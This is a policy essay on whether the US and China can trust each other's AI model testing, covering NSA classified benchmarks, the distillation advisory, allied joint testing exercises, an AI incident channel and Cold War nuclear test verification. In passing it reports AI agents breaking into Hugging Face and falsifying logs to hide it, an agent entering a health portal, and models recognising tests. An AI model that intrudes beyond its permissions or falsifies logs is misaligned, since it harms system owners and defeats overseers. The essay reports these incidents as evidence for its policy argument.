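Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, added a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a secret benchmark with a secret threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides which models cross it. The government then asks the developer for access to any model that does, for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure,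 receive it. The program is voluntary. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

The Federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors because they take no money from the developers. That might reassure Americans, but Chinese officials would probably just see one American defense institution vouching for another.

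Little can be said with confidence about classified testing in China. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI publish at least part of their results, but these don't show whether the Ministry of State Security or the armed forces run secret tests. In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and "weaponize" security flaws, The Korea Times reported. His ministry evidently follows American models, but the article doesn't show that it tests them. The ministry would have the same reasons as the NSA to keep any tests secret, so its silence would be weak evidence that it runs none. It is also unclear whether Chinese developers have to hand over models for security testing before release, and who would set the threshold if they do.

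### The House report and its classified annex

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees had received classified briefings, as well as documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The report's fifth finding is that stronger Chinese models bring greater risks, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are.

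The evidence in the report's foreword is mostly about hacking. An unnamed American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far in this field. Removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. The foreword also cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

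These examples support the claim that the risks are growing but offer little support for the claim about hidden differences, because the developer and NIST found Zhipu's hacking ability by testing for it. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called the report "a bit handwavy" on security and said that any AI system, wherever it was made, may have risks that are hard to detect. He was reassured that DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

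CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking is better public evidence. The model agreed with Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English, so a tester working only in English would have missed most of the problem. The finding that models can recognize tests also supports the committees' case, although it applies to American models at least as much.

The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but readers without clearance can't tell whether it describes a hidden fault found in a model or intelligence about the companies that make the models. The report's public annexes cover Zhipu's connection with the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and state support for AI developers. Secret material of that kind would provide some evidence about motives but little about how a downloaded model behaves.

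If the committees are right, reassuring test results are weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and ordinary tests miss 80% of such faults but never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 8%. But the weakness of the tests does not justify an initial estimate above 10%. That would require evidence about the models, which the committees' public examples do not provide.

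### The distillation advisory

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers to hide their locations, shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked them.

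For most of the companies, the advisory lists the American models they used and often the skills they were after. It says, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gives much less detail about how the agencies know this, possibly to protect intelligence sources or the records of American companies. Some American companies had already published their own figures. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the national security site Lawfare. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

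Even without the logs, a reader can find problems in the advisory. It says that DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, so the agencies may only have got the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have needed hidden accounts to use it. These problems are a reason to want the underlying evidence, though they don't refute the accusation.

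The Chinese government did not raise them. Its commerce ministry replied on September 9 that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* carries most of the statement, which describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. The ministry objected to security agencies issuing the advisory because this tied the interests of individual companies to national security. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that China's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

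The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out that the foreign ministry had answered none of the claims about particular companies. The commerce ministry's comparison with American practice is also weak, because Chinese developers let anyone download their open-weight models, while the advisory accuses Chinese companies of getting around access controls and breaking terms of use. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complained that the advisory "provided no evidence". That goes too far, since a detailed statement from three agencies is some evidence, but the agencies published little that a Chinese reader could check.

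China's Ministry of Commerce had made a more testable argument earlier, when American officials first threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* said the accusers ignored the extremely short interval between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days later, on July 16. Moonshot could hardly have built the whole model from Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in the last stage of training. Moonshot's training records or Anthropic's logs might settle whether it did, but neither company has an interest in showing them to the other side.

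### What the accusation does to Chinese scores

The accusation gives Americans a reason to discount Chinese scores even when the developer reported them honestly. In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

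This reasoning is partly sound, because a distilled model may be good mainly at the kinds of task its developer copied. Suppose such a model solves 95% of tasks that resemble the answers it was trained on and 50% of all others. It scores 77% on a public benchmark where 60% of the tasks are familiar, and 59% on a private one where only 20% are. Neither score results from cheating, but the public one overstates how well the model will do on new work. This could explain the larger gaps that CAISI and the WeirdML team found on private tests, but so could leaked questions or training aimed at the tests.

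An ability measured in a model is just as real if the model gained it through distillation. If a Z.ai model can break into a bank, it is equally dangerous to the bank whether or not it learned how from GPT-5.5. The accusation is more relevant to how well Chinese developers would do without access to American models, and to what their models cost. The agencies say, for example, that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Bessent's "never" also does not follow from distillation, because a developer can keep training a model afterward.

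The same distinction applies to the House report. It attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to extraction, yet its foreword says that in cybersecurity Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind. Both claims can be true only if the extracted abilities are real.

Anthropic in September accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude, The Korea Times reported. If that is true, someone who tests a Chinese company's online service might sometimes be measuring an American model. CAISI avoids this problem when it runs downloaded weights on its own servers.

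Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the distillation claims were "still contested allegations", but they can still influence policy. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted an analyst on the April memo as saying that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", were leading Americans to see technology competition with China as a matter of national security.

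### Inspection that reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why two states may fail to agree on inspections even when both would gain from an arms deal. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can keep the first state honest if

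(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one facing punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

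Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 units, G is 40 and k is 1, so the expected gain from cheating is 3. If spies would detect 10% of attempts, the expected loss is 1.9, which is less than the gain, and the deal fails. Inspectors who would detect 50% raise the expected loss to 5.5, so the deal can hold. But suppose the inspectors also discover weak points in the other state's defenses, and the monitor could gain 12 units by attacking those weak points. The deal creates only 10 units to share, so the monitor would do better by breaking the deal even if it received all 10.

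Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. By the same reasoning, a state's refusal to share an AI test is poor evidence that the result is false or that the state has something to hide.

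AI makes the trade-off harder in some ways. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect such agreements. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), their work suggests that inspectors need to see more when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that they learn more secrets when the technology is used throughout a state's other activities. Both conditions hold for a general-purpose model, which may repair software for one user and attack it for another. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but suggests that an agreement about superintelligence might hold despite an imperfect trade-off.

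Verification also depends on how much of a burden states will accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that they would accept less for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority. Mythos and the NSA's new role suggest that it is now a higher priority, at least in Washington.

### What a tester could afford to share

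Sharing a test is less intrusive than admitting weapons inspectors, but in both cases it matters how much the rival could check and what else it would learn.

| What the tester shares | What the rival could check | What else the rival might gain | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Almost nothing | Knowledge that a weakness exists | Low if the verdict is broad |
| Method | Whether the test was competent | Better ways to test models, or to hide faults from testers | Low for settings and scoring; high for detection techniques |
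| Questions | Whether they measure the danger | Weapons knowledge, or material to train on | High for nuclear and biological tests; lower for retired questions |
| Model access | Whether the score is right | The ability itself, and answers to distill | None for open-weight models; high for closed ones |

A verdict is easy to share but persuades few people, because a reader who suspects the tester of exaggerating can't check the classified evidence behind it.

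Publishing the ordinary details of a test's method provides the most useful information for the least risk to secrecy. A tester can disclose the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the scoring rule without revealing any weapons knowledge. These details might explain the gap between Concordia's and CAISI's scores on Cybench. Techniques for finding hidden faults, and any set-up based on classified intelligence, are less safe to publish.

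Testers can describe dangerous questions without publishing them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, which the government has since renamed CAISSI. Scale keeps the 600 questions private but has disclosed what subjects they cover, who checked them and how well about 30 models did. The models got roughly half of the questions right, and the best model got about 67%. They usually answered even after identifying that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Foreign readers can learn something from these details, but without the questions they have to take Scale's word that the benchmark measures real danger.

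Access to a closed model is the hardest thing to share, and the dispute over distillation has made sharing it harder. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can send such users to a weaker model without telling them. The warning signs of distillation include round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits, and a large evaluation could easily produce both. A Chinese laboratory that tested Claude through ordinary accounts might therefore get deliberately worse answers and underestimate what the model can do.

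Open-weight models avoid this problem because the rival country already has the weights. If American agencies ran a classified biological test on a Chinese open-weight model, they could publish a broad verdict and the test settings while keeping the questions secret. Chinese testers could then run their own classified questions on the same weights with the same settings. The two scores would not match exactly, but a large gap would show both governments that at least one of the tests needed to be rechecked.

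## Separate testing networks and the official US–China talks

Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Since then, they have practised showing each other their code and records, which often lets testers find out why their scores disagree. China does not belong to the network, which its members later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

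China had no national institute to send to the launch in November 2024. Singer and colleagues describe groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing that year to become the national institute, and websites that already claimed to represent it. CnAISDA did not appear in public until the Paris AI summit in February 2025. This explains why China missed the launch, but not why it has been absent since.

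The later reasons are probably political. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues expected hawkish attitudes in both countries to make it hard for CnAISDA to work with the Americans. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing also wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance and objects to rules driven by a small group of countries. Beijing might see a ten-member network as such a group. But it doesn't work only through the UN, since CnAISDA exists largely to deal with foreign institutes outside it.

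Secrecy is a weaker explanation. The network's first exercise used public questions and a model anyone can download, so a Chinese team could have taken part without learning anything confidential.

### What the allies found when they tested together

The American institute (now CAISI) and its British and Singaporean counterparts ran that first exercise in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some questions the passage doesn't answer; and MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The members thought the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but used them because they wanted to study the testing process. Their experts met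 weekly to compare notes.

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before it answered. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American run, 94.8% in the British run and 89.9% in the Singaporean run. It failed 10.1% of the problems in the Singaporean run, nearly three times the 3.6% it failed in the American run.

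The teams then shared their code and output and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each team's program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. For example, a program that expects "1200" might mark "$1,200" wrong, and a model that runs out of space halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, a little more than their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points could explain.

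If a Chinese institute had published the 89.9%, an American reader could easily have attributed it to bias, since Llama is an American model and a Chinese tester might want it to look weak. The two sides probably would not have exchanged their output, so a programming detail could have been mistaken for evidence of that bias.

The reading test produced a wider spread, this time without any mistake.

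| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The F1 score combines two measures of an answer:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer. Recall (R) is the share of words in the correct answer that the model gives. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", then P is two thirds, R is 1 and F1 is 80%, so the model loses a fifth of the marks for one extra word even though it identified the right person. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible would therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension, which may explain part of the American team's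 lead.

Debugging can't remove a gap like this, because each team ran the test it meant to run. The teams would first have to agree whether to measure the best the model can do or what an ordinary user gets from it. They dealt with the problem by reporting a range of scores across different set-ups. American and Chinese testers could do the same, and if their ranges overlapped, they might find no disagreement.

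Only the American institute ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its examples of reasoning in English, which may have held the model back in the other languages, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests more balanced. Native Chinese speakers could likewise help with CAISI's tests of Chinese models in Chinese, although Singapore could supply them without Beijing's help.

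In February 2025 the network published a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders and every other member except the United States as a participant. The United States had helped lead the first exercise.

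The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

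Agents are harder to score than mathematics problems. In a later joint test of data leaks, Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) noted that agents in the network's exercise had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. They also warned that human and automated judges can disagree because they interpret a task and its context differently. For example, if an agent forwards a customer's complaint to a supplier and leaves in the customer's home address, judges might disagree about whether that is a leak or normal business. Sharing code won't resolve such disagreements, and American and Chinese judges may have less in common on privacy than Singaporean and Korean ones.

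After three exercises, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* still described a common approach as something the work "aims to seed", even though the governments involved are friendly and their experts discuss their work with each other. Concordia AI's and CAISI's results on Cybench may differ by at least 33 points, more than three times the widest gap in the first exercise, but the two testers use different set-ups and have no routine for comparing them. A large difference between an American score and a Chinese one is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty until someone has looked at the code.

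### Who could test for China

CnAISDA does not seem to test models itself, although it looks like the obvious partner for CAISI. It is a coalition of existing institutions whose main work is to represent China in discussions abroad and advise the government at home. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of several organizations, so the structure is not unusual.

Several of CnAISDA's members do test models. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research center. Some of their tests check for content the government considers harmful to China's image, and others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. They add that the nature and quality of the tests are sometimes unclear. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection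 with AI. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and promotes industry, and it may be there to balance the members who care most about safety.

With a coalition, the Chinese government does not have to choose one official tester. This is a drawback for foreign governments, because two members could test the same model and reach different verdicts, and nobody outside China would know which verdict Beijing accepted.

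CnAISDA's unclear relationship with the government also makes it uncertain how far it can speak for the state. Its leaders say that the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some of the people behind it are well connected, including Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. They could carry a worrying result to the leadership, but that would not mean they could promise that China will act on it. The relationship may have become clearer since Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025.

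China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. It is unclear whether the organization would have any role in testing models. If it did, many Americans would probably regard its results much as Chinese readers regard CAISI's.

Some Chinese and Western experts already work together on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government started, has had Chinese scientists as advisers. One of them, Zeng Yi, directs a Beijing city institute that appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the report. Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, another leading figure in CnAISDA, have joined Western experts in public statements on extreme AI risks. These people agree that certain dangers deserve attention, which is easier than agreeing that a particular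 model has crossed a threshold.

Among governments, Singapore is the most promising go-between. It helped lead all three of the network's exercises and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A Singaporean laboratory, Neo Research, has also compared how well Chinese and American models recognize tests. In the first exercise, Singapore had an outlying score and traced the cause with its partners, and that experience may be useful.

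### From Geneva to the September summit

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI separately from both networks. In November 2023 the two governments agreed that they needed formal talks, and they held the first round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Several other Chinese agencies supported the foreign ministry, including the industry ministry that oversees CAICT.

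The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. At the talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk. If so, neither side needed to discuss test results to get what it wanted.

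Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these talks modest and identifies one significant advance. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government could agree to this without believing any of the other's claims about its AI models.

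Official talks resumed under President Trump in May 2026, when he and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the plan as a protocol for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* also quotes him as saying that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the protocol and "then roll those out to the world". He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably have expected the United States to teach its own methods rather than ask about China's.

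The September summit in Washington produced the first written terms. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). One is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in which the two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". According to the American version, both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list doesn't mention it.

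The two governments can evidently agree on a text while using different names for its subject. This does little harm in a dialogue, but it would matter more in an agreement on testing, because officials would have to decide which models count as "super intelligence". Neither list includes tests, evaluations or results.

### The incident channel

The notification channel was still unfinished after the summit. On September 21, Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, described it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The leaders agreed to set it up, but a week later, on October 3, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that Washington still planned to propose a notification system. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid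 AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several American specialists what the channel would need. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to do this. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover incidents that hurt people or badly damage the economy, such as an AI system accidentally disabling a hospital's computers.

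Such break-ins had already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

A government that receives an incident report has to decide whether to believe it, as it does with a test result. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, but a government that had launched an attack might well call it an accident. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks there is an 80% chance it got there by accident. If Washington then says it was an accident, Beijing learns almost nothing, because Washington would say so in either case.

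A warning is more convincing if it arrives before Beijing has noticed anything, because it helps Beijing defend itself and an attacker would rarely send one. If Washington would send an early warning after 70% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, a warning would raise Beijing's belief in an accident from 80% to about 98%. But once the channel exists, silence would make Beijing more suspicious. If no warning came and Beijing found the agent by itself, its belief in an accident would fall from 80% to about 56%.

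That could be dangerous if Washington was silent only because it didn't know. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a developer may not notice an accident at once, and its government can't warn others about an accident that nobody has reported to it. Suppose American officials would hear of only half of all accidents in time, and would therefore warn Beijing of 35% of all accidents. Beijing's belief in an accident after a silence should then fall only to about 73%. But Beijing can adjust for this only if it knows how well the American reporting system works, so Triolo's point about domestic reporting matters for both sides.

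He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. To prove that an agent is out of control, a government might have to share logs that reveal how it detects intrusions, and the other side could use that knowledge in a later attack.

### Bessent's promise and the Shenzhen summit

Testing became part of the official talks on November 10, when Bessent addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In his prepared remarks, he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and warned against illusions about their differences. The word "exchange" was more generous than his language in May, though he was announcing an expectation, not an agreement.

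Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific economies. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Neither government appears to have announced an exchange of testing practices.

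Trump told reporters the next day that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He also said after the summit that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he rejected any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks include no threshold for a dangerous model and no way to test for one. His language had changed somewhat since May, six months earlier, when he said that it was hard to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing.

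Bessent gave one specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much broader. If the two governments later disagreed about what their leaders had promised, they would have no common text to consult.

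In the same television interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that any AI-based attack comes from them. That is an overstatement, since agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. Some attackers do use Chinese models, and Bessent does not test models for CAISI. But he had also promised the exchange of testing practices, so Chinese officials who heard him exaggerate in public had a reason to discount what he told them about tests in private.

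The timing of American chip policy gave them another reason. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before the meeting. CAISI is part of that department. Its testers don't decide export policy, but officials in Beijing may find it hard to treat the department as a technical partner in the same week that it tightens restrictions on their companies' access to chips.

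Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Searches found no AI announcement from that meeting, though one may exist.

### Practices, results and acceptance

"Cooperation on testing" can mean several different things, and a government can agree to one without agreeing to the others.

| Step | Example | Public position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange views on risk | Officials explain which dangers worry them most | Agreed in September |
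| Report incidents | Washington warns Beijing about an agent that has escaped control | Agreed in September, with no public threshold |
| Exchange testing practices | Each side explains its token budgets, tools and scoring rules | Expected by Bessent, with no known Chinese confirmation |
| Exchange results | CAICT tells Washington which models it rated worst | No known agreement |
| Accept results | Beijing delays a Chinese model because CAISI found it dangerous | No known agreement |

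Exchanging practices is the easiest of the last three steps, and much of it already happens without any agreement. The international network publishes its advice on testing, and CAICT has pointed Chinese companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks. Shanghai AI Lab publishes its framework in English. Official talks would add most by covering the details that testers leave out of their reports.

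To exchange results, each side would have to share information it now withholds. CAISI has completed many evaluations of American models without publishing the scores, and CAICT publishes most of its scores without naming the models. Sharing these details could embarrass companies at home and help the other side's hackers. Each government would also have to decide whether it was seeing all of the other's results or only a flattering selection.

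Even after a full exchange, each government could ignore what it received. The international network's first exercise produced agreed scores on one test, but its purpose was to improve methods, and it did not commit any member to act on another's findings. Britain and the United States went further by signing a joint assessment of Kimi K3, but they are close allies and were judging a third country's model. It is much harder for a government to accept a rival's verdict on its own country's model, because a wrong verdict would hurt its own companies.

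The international network's technical experts met every week from the start, and they found the error in the Singaporean score. Diplomats and security officials led the talks in Geneva, and the Treasury secretary has been the main public voice on the American side in 2026. These officials can agree that testing practices should be exchanged, but they can't work out why two programs scored the same answer differently. Whether the promised exchange is useful will depend largely on whether the two governments send people with the technical knowledge to do that.

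## How the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests

In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent senior scientists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva, where diplomats could not agree on how to measure underground nuclear explosions. This led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before. By 1990 the United States had lowered its estimates of the size of Soviet tests and softened its accusation, made for most of a decade, that the Soviets were cheating.

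### The charge of cheating

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 1976 it limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the limit. Each planned to check the other's tests by recording ground vibrations at seismic stations outside the other's borders.

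Almost as soon as the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the Carter administration complained in private, that Moscow firmly rejected the complaint, and that from 1981 the American government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

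### What the rock does to the reading

An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure the waves at many stations, correct for distance and average the results into a magnitude, m. They then work out the yield, Y, which is the energy released in kilotons, from

m = a + b·log₁₀(Y)

They get the constants a and b from explosions whose yield they already know. For the Americans, these were mostly their own tests in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there than in Nevada.

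The US government kept its constants secret, but *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives constants for both sites. Solving the formula for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b), so the same reading of 6.1 gives very different yields with each site's constants.

| Constants | a | b | (6.1 − a) ÷ b | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.20 | About 158 kilotons |
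| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 2.69 | About 490 kilotons |

With the Nevada constants, a Soviet test close to the limit looks more than three times as large as the treaty allows, even though the instruments are accurate and nobody has lied.

The Semipalatinsk constants in the table date from 1992, after the dispute had ended, but the Americans had encountered the problem by 1965. That year they exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island with colder rock than Nevada's, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

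Soviet negotiators had offered an even earlier clue in 1960, when they said that an underground blast of 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced a seismic signal as strong as that of a 5,000-ton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected this because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and his colleagues find the Soviet statement understandable now that the difference between the two sites is known. Latter had a fair reason for doubt, but the Americans missed a useful hint about Soviet geology as a result.

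### Half a correction

In 1977 the Air Force center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction for geology. To avoid underestimating the tests, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested.

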